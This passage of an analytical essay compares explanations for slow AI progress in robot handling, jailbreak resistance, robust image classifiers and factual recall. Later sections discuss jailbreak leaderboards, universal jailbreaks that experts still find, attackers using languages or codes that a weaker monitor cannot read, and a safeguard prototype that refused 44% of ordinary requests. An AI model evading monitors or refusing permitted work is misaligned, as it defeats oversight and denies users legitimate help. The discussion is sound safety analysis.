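|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Generalist's averages for the two older versions, 19% and 64%, exactly match the averages of these three tasks, so the comparison appears to use only those three. Generalist ran the tests itself, and its announcement doesn't include the number of trials for each percentage.

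The company also released recordings of the robot doing six tasks for long periods without human intervention. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, serviced vacuum cleaners and folded boxes over 200 times each, packed phones over 100 times, folded 86 T-shirts, and sorted car parts into kits for an hour.

A robot with a true success rate of 99% would complete 200 attempts in a row about 13% of the time, so runs of that length are plausible at the claimed rate. It would almost never complete 1,800 in a row, so block packing must be considerably more reliable than 99%, provided that every attempt in the run succeeded. The run of 86 T-shirts is weaker evidence, because a robot that failed 3% of the time would still complete it about once in 14 tries, and a company can choose which recording to publish. A run "without intervention" may also include some badly folded shirts that nobody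 corrected.

The result is compatible with the low scores in the public tests because the conditions were so different. Generalist's robots repeated one task in one setting after training on it. The policies in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense and in the larger part of RoboColosseum were tested on tasks they hadn't been prepared for. Neither test included GEN-1, so its performance on unfamiliar tasks is unknown, and the public scores may understate what the best private systems can do.

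Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that others would need a higher rate to be useful. Still, if the figures are right, the company nearly eliminated failures on these tasks in five months. Progress on repetitive work in a fixed place may therefore no longer have been slow by the spring of 2026.

### Reliability over many steps

A success rate of 99% is good enough for some jobs and poor for others. A robot doing a long job has the same difficulty as an attacker who needs many successes in a row. If a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing n independent steps, each with a probability p of success, is

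P = pⁿ

At 99% per step, a job with 20 steps succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A robot's measured reliability depends on what counts as a step. Folding a box takes several movements, so a robot that folds 99% of its boxes must succeed more than 99% of the time on most of those movements. If there were ten equally difficult movements, each would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

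A task is less likely to succeed the more steps it has that must all go right, which helps explain why robots were adopted in warehouses first. Each warehouse pick is a separate job, so one failure doesn't affect the next. A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day at 99% reliability needs help about ten times, and a person watching several machines can provide it. A household robot has nobody standing by, and clearing a kitchen involves dozens of objects. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with over 90% reliability could open a large consumer market. For a chore with 20 steps, 90% reliability overall requires about 99.5% at each step, in a home that the robot's developers have never seen.

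Robots can do better than the formula predicts if they notice a failure and try again. Suppose a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, always notices when it has failed, and gets one more independent try. Both tries fail once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 82% to 99.8%. Generalist reports that GEN-1 recovers in this way, for example by putting down a badly held washer and picking it up again.

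Noticing a failure can be difficult. Guru and colleagues asked four AI models that interpret images to watch recordings of robots and decide whether each attempt succeeded and, if not, how it failed. The best model averaged about 52%. Some failures can't be repaired even when the robot notices them. A robot can put a dropped sock back in the basket, but many cooking steps depend on timing, and it can't undo overcooked pasta by trying again.

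## Why robot handling lagged, and what general-purpose models changed in 2026

The most common explanation for the slow progress of robot handling is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had written for other purposes, but nobody had recorded hand movements on a comparable scale. Other explanations include a lack of touch sensing, fragile hands, unrealistic simulations and the cost of testing on real machines. Each of these explanations needs to be re-examined because, in the autumn of 2026, AI models not built for robots began to outperform policies trained on robot recordings.

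### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put a number on the shortage in 2025. He estimated how much text there is on the internet and how long one person would take to read it. The answer was about 100,000 years, according to The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Someone who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would get through

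250 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 131 million words a year

so 100,000 years of reading is about 13 trillion words. It is also about 876 million hours. In teleoperation, eight hours of work produces eight hours of data. If 10,000 people each steered robots for 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 44 years to record that much.

Goldberg expects robots to need even more than 100,000 years of data, because he thinks handling objects is more complex than language. But hours of reading and hours of movement are only loosely comparable, since an hour of robot recording includes video and thousands of motor commands, while an hour of reading covers only about 15,000 words. The 100,000-year estimate is good evidence that robots have had far less to learn from than language models, but it doesn't establish how much data robots need.

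Goldberg doubts the obvious shortcuts to training data, video and simulation. Videos of people at work are plentiful, but exact three-dimensional movements are hard to recover from two-dimensional images. Robots have learned to run and do backflips in simulation, but it has worked poorly for useful work with the hands. He would instead use conventional engineering, with physics and explicit models of the surroundings, to make a robot good enough to sell, and then collect data while it works. Waymo improves its robotaxis this way, and Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does the same with its package-sorting robots. This is a sensible way to fund data collection, though a package-sorting robot will mostly collect data about that one task.

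### Whether more robot data is enough

Many companies are betting that enough data will improve robot models as it did language models. Generalist offered some of the best evidence for this in November 2025, after training its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of real-world handling data. It was adding about 10,000 hours a week. The model's errors in predicting movements fell smoothly as the data grew, much as language models' errors had. Models with about a billion parameters stopped learning from new data, while those with seven billion or more kept improving.

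Those 270,000 hours amount to about 31 years, less than 1/3,000 of Goldberg's figure. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need nearly 1,700 years to reach that figure. Yet GEN-1, released five months later, averaged 99% on several repetitive tasks. If that result is right, such tasks need only a tiny fraction of the data Goldberg had in mind.

However, adding data of one narrow kind can achieve very little. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained policies in simulation to pick up a named object from five on a table. A small policy called SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time when each object stayed within a few centimetres of its usual place. It succeeded 2% of the time when the objects could be anywhere, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 made no real difference.

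The policy had apparently learned where each object usually was rather than what it looked like. To check, Emukpere and colleagues kept the objects near five fixed places but paired objects with places in combinations the policy had never seen. Success fell from 44% to 0%, although the policy still grasped some object 31% of the time.

π0.5, which is about eight times as large as SmolVLA, did improve slightly with more data, which fits Generalist's finding about size. Each demonstration also lasted only 2.5 seconds, so 100,000 of them add up to about 69 hours of a single task. The experiment is good evidence that repetition doesn't teach a small policy to follow instructions. It is weak evidence against collecting hundreds of thousands of varied hours.

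### Touch, hands and practice

Rodney Brooks thinks many of these recordings leave out the information that matters most. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he criticises plans by Tesla and the robot maker Figure to train humanoids on videos of people, which contain no record of force or touch. Teleoperation adds little, because the operator gets at most crude feedback from the robot's hands. Brooks also rejects the comparison with speech recognition. He argues that learning from large collections of speech worked because engineers first converted the sound into a form that kept what a listener needs. They did this with methods from decades of telephone research, and they have no comparable tradition for touch.

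An experiment with GPT-6 Astra supports him on the value of touch. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the model control a simulated robot in five tasks that depend on contact, such as plugging in an HDMI connector. It succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, and in 50% when it also received the contact forces as numbers. The model could evidently use touch without extra training, but it still failed half the time, so missing touch was only part of the problem.

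Hands are another weak point. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, and the usual robot hand is still a two-finger gripper, a design from the mid-1960s. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but others have run into the same problem. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tested the model on eight real robots, describes finger joints that stalled under load and a hand that had to stop when it reached 62 °C.

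Simulation avoids such wear, but it only helps if its results carry over to real machines. For the *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the company X Square Robot tuned its simulated arms until they followed the real ones to within millimetres. Simulated and real scores then had a correlation of 0.84, so the simulation accounted for about 70% of the variation in real scores, which is enough to be useful for comparing policies. But the best policy's success rate still fell from 53.9% in familiar simulated conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones, so accurate physics alone did not make the policy transfer well to new conditions.

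The alternative is to practice on real robots, which is slow because a robot makes one attempt at a time, while a simulator can run many in parallel. A mistake on a real robot can also break something. Reinforcement learning is therefore much harder to use on robots than on mathematics problems.

### How a general-purpose model controls an arm

In November 2026, researchers at Apple reported on an approach that needs no robot demonstrations. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, connected general-purpose models to robot arms through AMP1, a harness, meaning software that gives a model access to tools. The model receives the instruction, camera images, distance measurements and the arm's position. It acts by writing short Python programs, which describe each movement as a series of waypoints:

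w = (T, t, g)

T is the position and orientation of the gripper, t is the time at which it should arrive, and g is whether it should be open or closed. Conventional software calculates the joint angles and rejects any movement that is too fast or out of reach. The harness contains no routines for grasping, pushing or placing, so the model has to work out how to do these things. After a movement, it uses new images to choose its next action.

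In one simulated task, Claude Opus 5.5 put a banana in a bowl in eight rounds of this kind. It measured the banana and reasoned that the centre of a curved object might lie in empty space, so it chose a grasping point on the fruit. When a check of the planned path predicted that the fingers would touch the table, the model raised the grasp slightly. After lifting the banana, it saw that the gripper had closed further, which suggested that the fruit had slipped. It estimated that the banana now hung about 7 cm below the gripper and carried it high enough to clear the bowl's rim.

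The model also found ways around the limits of its gripper. In a real-world trial, it had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was upside down on a bin and too wide to grasp. The model slid the plate against the bin, then pushed the bowl off the edge of the bin and onto the plate.

### Results on real and simulated robots

Bagherieh and colleagues compared Opus 5.5 with two specialist policies, π0.5 and FLUX 3 Action, on 12 real tasks. They made nine attempts at each task, spread over three copies of the same robot. FLUX 3 Action is a world-action model, a type of policy that both chooses movements and predicts how the scene will change.

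| System | Successes in 108 trials | Average time per success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | 104 | 280 seconds |
| Opus 5.5 with AMP1, no error recovery | 94 | 283 seconds |
| FLUX 3 Action | 49 | 44 seconds |
| π0.5 | 30 | 62 seconds |

The second row is the fairer comparison because it removes an advantage Opus 5.5 had over the specialists. When the arm hit something and its safety system stopped it, Opus 5.5 could normally clear the error and carry on, while a specialist's trial ended. Without this advantage, Opus 5.5's successes at packing canned food fell from nine out of nine to three, but its total was still nearly twice that of FLUX 3 Action.

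The choice of tasks matters too. Apple's researchers designed them, and many require memory, planning or a careful reading of the instruction. All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time, but neither specialist ever put all the lemons and an orange on a plate, and both often grasped the wrong objects. The difference between the systems therefore reflects understanding at least as much as skill in moving the gripper. Emukpere and colleagues similarly found that their policies were better at grasping than at choosing what to grasp.

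The team ran many more trials on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. With the same harness, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 85.6%, while the best specialist on the public ranking reached 51.0%. Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, so general-purpose models improved greatly at these tasks in about a year. Their developers don't fully disclose the training data, so robot recordings may have contributed.

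A comparison by Bagherieh and colleagues suggests that the harness can matter as much as the model. They compared AMP1 with Astranomy, an Nvidia system that asks the model for one small movement at a time and doesn't let it run code. With Opus 5.5 on 30 of the RoboLab tasks, AMP1 succeeded on 84.7% of attempts and Astranomy on 25.3%. That 59-point difference is larger than the 48-point difference between the two Claude models. The paper's conclusion that the model matters far more than the harness does hold for the harness variations they tried.

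The result gives some support to Goldberg's case for engineering, because AMP1 relies on conventional software for geometry and motion. But when the researchers added more engineering, in the form of ready-made routines for grasping and placing, the weakest model gained 17.6 points while the four strongest lost up to 7.5. The routines hid failures that a strong model could have detected and corrected.

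The team attributes 121 of Gemini's 173 failures to the benchmark. In 44 of these, the scoring program rejected a result that satisfied the instruction, and counting them as successes would raise the score to 89.3%. The other 77 involved objects that a standard gripper struggles to hold, such as a pomegranate wider than the gripper's opening. A household robot would encounter such objects too, so these failures are hard to dismiss as faults in the benchmark.

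### Practice with a written memory

Opus 5.5 did much worse at first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two arms, succeeding 26.4% of the time with only camera images and no distance measurements. Bagherieh and colleagues then let it practice each task up to 48 times, in batches of four, and told it only whether each attempt had succeeded. After every batch, one copy of the model reviewed the attempts and saved notes and code for use in later ones, but the model's parameters never changed. Its success rate on new arrangements of the objects rose to 84.1%, compared with 68.9% for the best system on the public ranking.

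In one task, the robot had to stand a mahjong tile at the end of a row. The instruction didn't mention that the tile had to be the right way up. The model compared the final images of a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the symbol was upside down in the failed one, and wrote down which end of the tile was the top. After one more round of practice, its success rate on new arrangements had risen from 10% to 100%.

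The 84.1% is probably higher than a single run would achieve, because the team ran the whole practice process five times for each task and kept the memory that did best on a separate set of arrangements. With up to 48 attempts per run, five runs of each of the 42 tasks could total 10,080 attempts, although practice often ended early. At 280 seconds each, 10,080 attempts would take a real robot about 780 hours, not counting the time to put objects back.

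The model also improved with less practice, when it attempted each task once, in random order, and kept only general lessons. This raised its success rate across all the tasks to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve, which it had not yet attempted, had risen from 24% to 47%. Many of these lessons were about the robot itself, such as its physical limits and how to manage without distance measurements, and were useful for every task.

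Weaker models learned less from practice. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with its own notes, but 42.7% with notes from Opus 5.5. A capable model can therefore write notes for a cheaper one to use.

### Delay

An average success on the real robot took 280 seconds, but the arm moved for only 69 of them. Reasoning, running code and processing images took most of the other 211. That time didn't count toward the five-minute limit on each trial, and the simulators paused during it. The model also can't change a movement once it has begun. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that a moving target or a slipping object may need a faster response, and that most of their tests involved objects that stay still.

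*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated kitchen where time kept passing while GPT-6 Astra chose its actions. The model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it was turned off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. Walking is even harder. According to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second run with a simulated humanoid needed 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours.

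Apple's researchers argue that speeding up a capable system will be easier than adding capability to a fast one. They suggest reusing code, planning the next movement during the current one, and training fast policies on recordings of the general-purpose model at work. A preprint from the same month supports the first idea. Programs that a team developed with Opus 5.5 ran without the model and succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on a real two-armed robot, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026). The trials covered only eight tasks, so they provide little evidence of how such programs would handle new ones.

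### Tests by other groups

The Apple study was only weeks old in early December 2026. The closest outside evidence comes from slightly earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, which used other harnesses and so can't confirm or refute Apple's numbers. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives these results on real robots, all without demonstrations:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
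| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Moving around to search for things | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |
| Grasping with multi-finger hands | 0 of 3 |
| The same, with grasping scripts written by people | 3 of 3 |

Zhou and colleagues tried five tasks on another real robot with two arms and simple grippers. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and 20 of 25 after seeing one of a similar task. It placed a block in a bowl every time. When a peach was in the way of a mango, it never grasped the mango without a demonstration, but succeeded in three of five attempts after seeing one. In another task, it knocked over the shelf it was meant to rearrange. These samples are small, but both groups found that simple picking and placing was reliable and tasks with tighter physical constraints were not.

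General-purpose models can also misunderstand a scene. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models controlling a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to expose failures. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models nearly always behaved well when given written descriptions of the same situations, so a large part of the problem was that they misunderstood their surroundings.

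Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test of ten household and industrial tasks that may provide an independent check on learning from practice. Each model practices a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes.

### What remains of the missing-data account

The strong version of the missing-data account, that robots need 100,000 years of robot recordings, now looks wrong for picking and placing with a simple gripper, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could both do it without demonstrations of the task. A weaker version still fits. Specialist policies had to learn what objects are and what instructions mean partly from scarce robot data, while general-purpose models could learn much of that from text and images. General-purpose models mainly widen the range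 of tasks robots can do. Even with error recovery, Opus 5.5 succeeded in about 96% of real trials, compared with the 99% that warehouse robots already achieve on their narrower job.

Robots still seem to lack both the data and the touch needed for contact-rich assembly. GPT-6 Astra never inserted a plug on a real robot, and none of Apple's 12 real tasks required a tight fit. Force readings helped in simulation, and on a real robot a single demonstration raised success at fitting a block into a close-fitting cup from two in five attempts to four in five. Practice may also help, since RoboDojo includes precise tasks such as plugging in a charger, but nobody has shown that gains there carry over to real sockets.

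Movements learned from robot data also remain useful. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 15.6%, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. When π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra corrected them, the rate rose to 25.8%. Adding information from demonstrations raised it to 54.2%, though this took about seven times as much text processing.

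The Apple study can't resolve questions about in-hand manipulation because its real robots had only two-finger grippers. Tests with multi-finger hands suggest that data specific to the hand still matters a great deal. On a simulated humanoid with such hands, GPT-6 Astra scored 19%, while the best policy trained on robot data scored 60.5% (Zhou et al.). On DexJoCo, another simulated test with such hands, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.3% when it could study demonstrations and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. A real hand may overheat or drop the object long before taking that many steps.

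Better models can compensate for some missing equipment. Using only ordinary camera images, Opus 5.5 still succeeded on 75.8% of the RoboLab tasks, partly by estimating distances from several views. But it can't detect forces that no sensor measures or make a finger joint last longer.

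## Which explanation fits all the cases

Missing data explains much of the delay in robot handling but has little obvious connection to jailbreaks. An explanation for every slow domain has to cover both and also be consistent with the fast domains. For example, if progress was slow because results were hard to check, domains where results are easy to check should have moved quickly.

The explanation has to fit seven cases. AI improved quickly at olympiad mathematics and computer use. Progress was slow in making image classifiers harder to fool, preventing jailbreaks and getting robots to handle objects, at least until 2026. False answers about obscure facts count as two cases because recalling more facts and guessing less are separate skills that improved at different speeds.

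### Verifier's law

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku takes many tries, but anyone can quickly confirm a finished grid. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Under this "verifier's law", AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier:

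- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution
- the checker can rank solutions from better to worse

The verifiability explanation rests on reinforcement learning, which depends on large numbers of scored attempts. It fits the two fast cases, mathematics and computer use, well. Mathematics problems came with answer keys. Computer use had few scoring scripts at first, so developers had AI agents write them. Wei writes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of software tests. Verifiability is therefore partly a result of investment, and a domain that lacks it may gain it later.

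Wei supports the law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without the first four conditions. The benchmark record therefore contains few tasks that are hard to check, and it can't show how AI would have done on such tasks.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One of their examples of open-ended work is AI research, where someone has to decide which questions are worth pursuing and when an approach has failed.

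Their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it.

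A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew an AI had done the work, and developers have released stronger models since.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published broader tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

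These results support the idea of a chasm, but none of the slow domains here is open-ended in that sense. Each has a clear test of success, such as whether a birthday is correct or a plug is in its socket.

### Obscure facts with an answer key

Short factual questions are a counterexample to the simple form of verifier's law. SimpleQA's questions have agreed answers that a program can check in parallel, so they meet Wei's conditions about as well as mathematics problems do. Yet the best models still fail to answer about a third of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a similar test.

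One possible defence is that the law covers only solvable tasks, which excludes recalling facts missing from the training text. This keeps the law true as worded, but it means that missing information explains the slow progress and ease of checking adds nothing to the explanation.

Another defence is that people rarely ask quiz questions. As Wei notes, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Fan and colleagues had this problem when they graded long answers. This may well explain why false claims remain in long answers, but it doesn't explain the low scores on the quiz.

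Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes cases where a program can check the very problem someone wants solved, such as a coding task that comes with its own tests, from cases where developers have answers only to related problems, such as earlier competition questions. Training on related problems helps only if the lessons carry over. A method learned on one geometry problem may work on the next, but learning one painter's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's. Geometry problems and birthday questions with known answers are equally easy to check, so something else must explain the difference in progress.

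Guessing is different because declining when unsure is a habit that can carry over to new questions. A program can also reward that habit, as the experiments with small models showed. Verifier's law therefore implies that false answers should have fallen soon after developers made reducing them a priority in 2023. At Google they fell sharply only between late 2025 and autumn 2026, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than its predecessor. Easy checking is consistent with how quickly Google improved, but not with the delay beforehand.

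### Checking that no failure remains

For classifiers and jailbreaks, the important distinction is between checking one attempt and checking that no failure exists. A program can test one altered picture in a fraction of a second. To test a CIFAR-10 classifier against every permitted change to a single picture, it would have to try up to 17 values for each of 3,072 numbers, since each may stay the same or move by up to eight steps in either direction. The number of possible pictures is up to

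17^3072 ≈ 10^3780

No computer could test a defence against every input an attacker might use. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover all of them at once, but the top defences in the public ranking have no such proof. Jailbreak defences are even harder to check, because nobody can list the possible inputs.

An attacker's success is much easier to verify than a defender's. A program can usually recognise a successful attack, but a defender can't conclude from a failed search that no jailbreak remains.

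With this change, verifiability explains the slow progress in both domains that involve an opponent. It also explains why reviewers in 2018 accepted papers on defences that didn't work. But it doesn't explain the slow progress on obscure facts, where developers want a better average and can measure it directly.

Robot handling fits the original form of the law better. A person can see whether a towel is folded, but the best AI judge in Guru and colleagues' test identified outcomes correctly only about half the time. Each real attempt also takes minutes, and someone has to put the objects back. Wei thinks progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. However, simulators already offer fast attempts and automatic scoring, and robots trained in them have still struggled with useful work when the real task differed from the practice.

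### What an opponent explains

The presence of an opponent explains why a safeguard can work on nearly all inputs and still fail. Opponents also make old test results less reliable. The security company F5 ranks models in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), where a higher score means a more secure model. Between editions, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 fell from 91.03 to 73.31 and another fell from 92.37 to 77.58. F5 lists these as the same versions, so the scores most likely fell because F5 had updated its attacks.

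An opponent that adapts to a system's weaknesses can't be the general explanation, because progress was slow in both factual question answering and towel folding, which have no such opponent. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that earlier models had got wrong, which made the test harder, but the questions then stayed the same. A towel may fold in an unexpected way, but not in response to the robot's weaknesses.

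An opponent does not always slow progress, either. Go programs surpassed the best human players largely by practicing against copies of themselves. Adversarial training resembles this practice, but the contest is less even. A Go program can respond to each move and only needs to win most of its games. A classifier is fixed before the attack begins, and the attacker can then search for the worst permitted change to each picture.

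The strength of the opponent also matters. By mid-2026, low-effort attacks based on public techniques no longer produced universal jailbreaks in the best-defended models, although experts could still find them. The presence of an opponent explains why some gaps persist, but is little help in estimating how much work it takes to find them.

### Data that developers can't generate

Computer use once had a data shortage too. Developers relied on recordings of people at work until they learned to generate practice tasks and run them on simulated computers. If an attempt takes five minutes, 10,000 simulated computers can make 2.88 million attempts a day. One robot can make at most 288, and fewer if someone has to reset the scene between attempts.

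Practice on simulated computers carried over to real work because a simulated computer can run the same spreadsheet program that an office worker uses. In robot handling, a simulated towel only approximates a real one. Both domains started with too few examples, but only in computer use could developers cheaply produce more that closely matched the real task.

Rare facts are even harder to generate. A language model can write a new arithmetic problem, and a calculator can work out the answer. But if the model writes a new birthday for a real person, the date is only a guess, and training on it would teach the model a falsehood. The model can get such facts only by reading more documents or searching for them.

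Search tests this explanation directly. GPT-5-thinking's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 55% to 95% when it could look things up. Supplying the missing information eliminated most of the errors, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between rare facts and wrong answers. Data also helps robots, but more narrowly. In RoboColosseum, the best policies did well on fixed arm tasks after training on demonstrations of them, but all systems mostly failed at tasks they had not been prepared for.

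A shortage of data is a weaker explanation in other domains. Extra images made image classifiers more robust, but with diminishing returns, even after developers could generate hundreds of millions of them. Attack prompts are also plentiful because language models can write them. Models kept guessing even though developers could easily produce questions that a model should decline to answer.

The robot results of 2026 also show how hard it is to tell in advance which data are missing. In Apple's study, a general-purpose model given no demonstrations could do tasks that specialist policies often couldn't. Text and pictures apparently already contained some of what robots needed.

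### Perfection, usefulness and effort

The expectation of perfection doesn't fully explain why these cases look slow. It partly explains jailbreaks, where the strictest goal is to have no universal jailbreak at all. But the best classifier's robust accuracy is 73.71%, compared with about 90% for people, and Physical Intelligence's robots completed about half of a set of household tasks. These systems are missing much more than the last few percentage points. A strict standard also doesn't always make progress look slow, since AI systems went from solving four problems to full marks in Olympiad mathematics in two years.

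Trade-offs with usefulness explain more of the cases. In some slow domains, developers could easily eliminate failures by making the system useless. No attacker can fool a classifier that labels every picture a cat, and no jailbreak works on a model that refuses every request. A model that always says "I don't know" never gives a false answer. The hard part is reducing failures while keeping the system useful. Mathematics and computer use don't have this trade-off, because solving more problems makes a model more useful.

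The trade-off between blocking jailbreaks and answering ordinary requests can matter a lot. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's strict 2025 prototype, but the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. A company willing to accept that rate might have closed much of the gap by then, at least for the kinds of harm the prototype covered. The trade-off also fits the difference between biology and hacking. It doesn't explain slow progress in recall or robot handling, because a model that knows more facts or a robot that drops fewer things is more useful.

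Uneven effort is another possibility. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already existed. A person could find some of the ingredients for these attacks on public forums and code sites in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand and relies only on defences that other developers already use.

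The UK AI Security Institute likewise concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them. Companies also decide which of their systems get the most advanced protection. Differences in company investment explain the more than hundredfold difference in FAR.AI's cost estimates well, because all four models faced the same attacks.

It doesn't explain why experts could still break the strongest models. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor and acknowledges that it tested a sample of known attacks. Five days after the launch, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and a co-author wrote that developers' safeguards "are not robust" (Barton-Cooper and Gleave). The two statements are compatible because companies can choose to stop easy attacks, but so far no amount of effort has reliably stopped experts. Gleave had also become more hopeful.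 The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse, after a decade of work on the problem.

Effort probably explains much of the history of guessing too, since companies with models of similar ability reached very different rates of guessing. It explains robot handling poorly, because that field attracted large sums for years. Image classifiers are in between, with thousands of research papers but little sign of a large product budget.

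### Domains that improve with general ability

Some weaknesses shrink as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured which safety test scores improve this way. The study combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen ability benchmarks into one general score per model. This score captured as much of the difference between models as a single number can, about 71% of the variation in benchmark results.

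They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by general score matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. For tests with pictures, they measured ability by accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
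| Naturally confusing photographs | 0.98 |
| Stating accurate levels of confidence | 0.20 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Resisting small deliberate changes to photographs | −0.42 |

General ability seems to have given models little protection against jailbreaks. The negative correlations don't establish that more capable models were easier to break, because only one of the three is strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With 26 models, that requires a correlation of about 0.39 in either direction.

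The UK AI Security Institute found much the same in 2025, using data from a public contest in which people attacked many models. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and reported an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The corresponding correlation is about 0.31, and Davies confirmed that the slight trend was upward. He recalled that some people had expected smarter models to understand a harmful situation well enough to refuse. The institute also described how a model's greater ability could help an attacker, who might talk to it in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system can't interpret.

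Newer evidence is more limited. F5 gave the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a security score of 98.32 and the newer GPT-5.5 only 65.35. But F5's scores for the same model can change sharply between editions, and the two models come from companies with different safeguards. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other avoids the second problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's own refusals were no better overall than GPT-5.5's. GPT-6 Astra's were far better after OpenAI worked on them, but resistance then declined in two newer models. Targeted effort explains this pattern better than general ability does.

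Ren and colleagues' results on confidence help explain why recall and guessing improved separately. One measure, the Brier score, takes the probability a model gives for being right, subtracts 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, and averages the squares. A lower score is better. The score has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is how often the model is right when it states a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always states 50% confidence and is right 50% of the time, while another always states 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. The second model's score is better only because it is right more often. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for calibration alone.

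Recall therefore tends to improve with general ability, as the gains of larger models also suggest, while knowing when to decline needs separate work. Robot handling also began to improve with general ability in 2026, when successive Claude models got much better at simulated tasks while the software around them stayed the same. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that bigger models won't solve. That is sensible advice, but progress that comes with general ability can still be slow, as it was for recall.

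### The explanations compared

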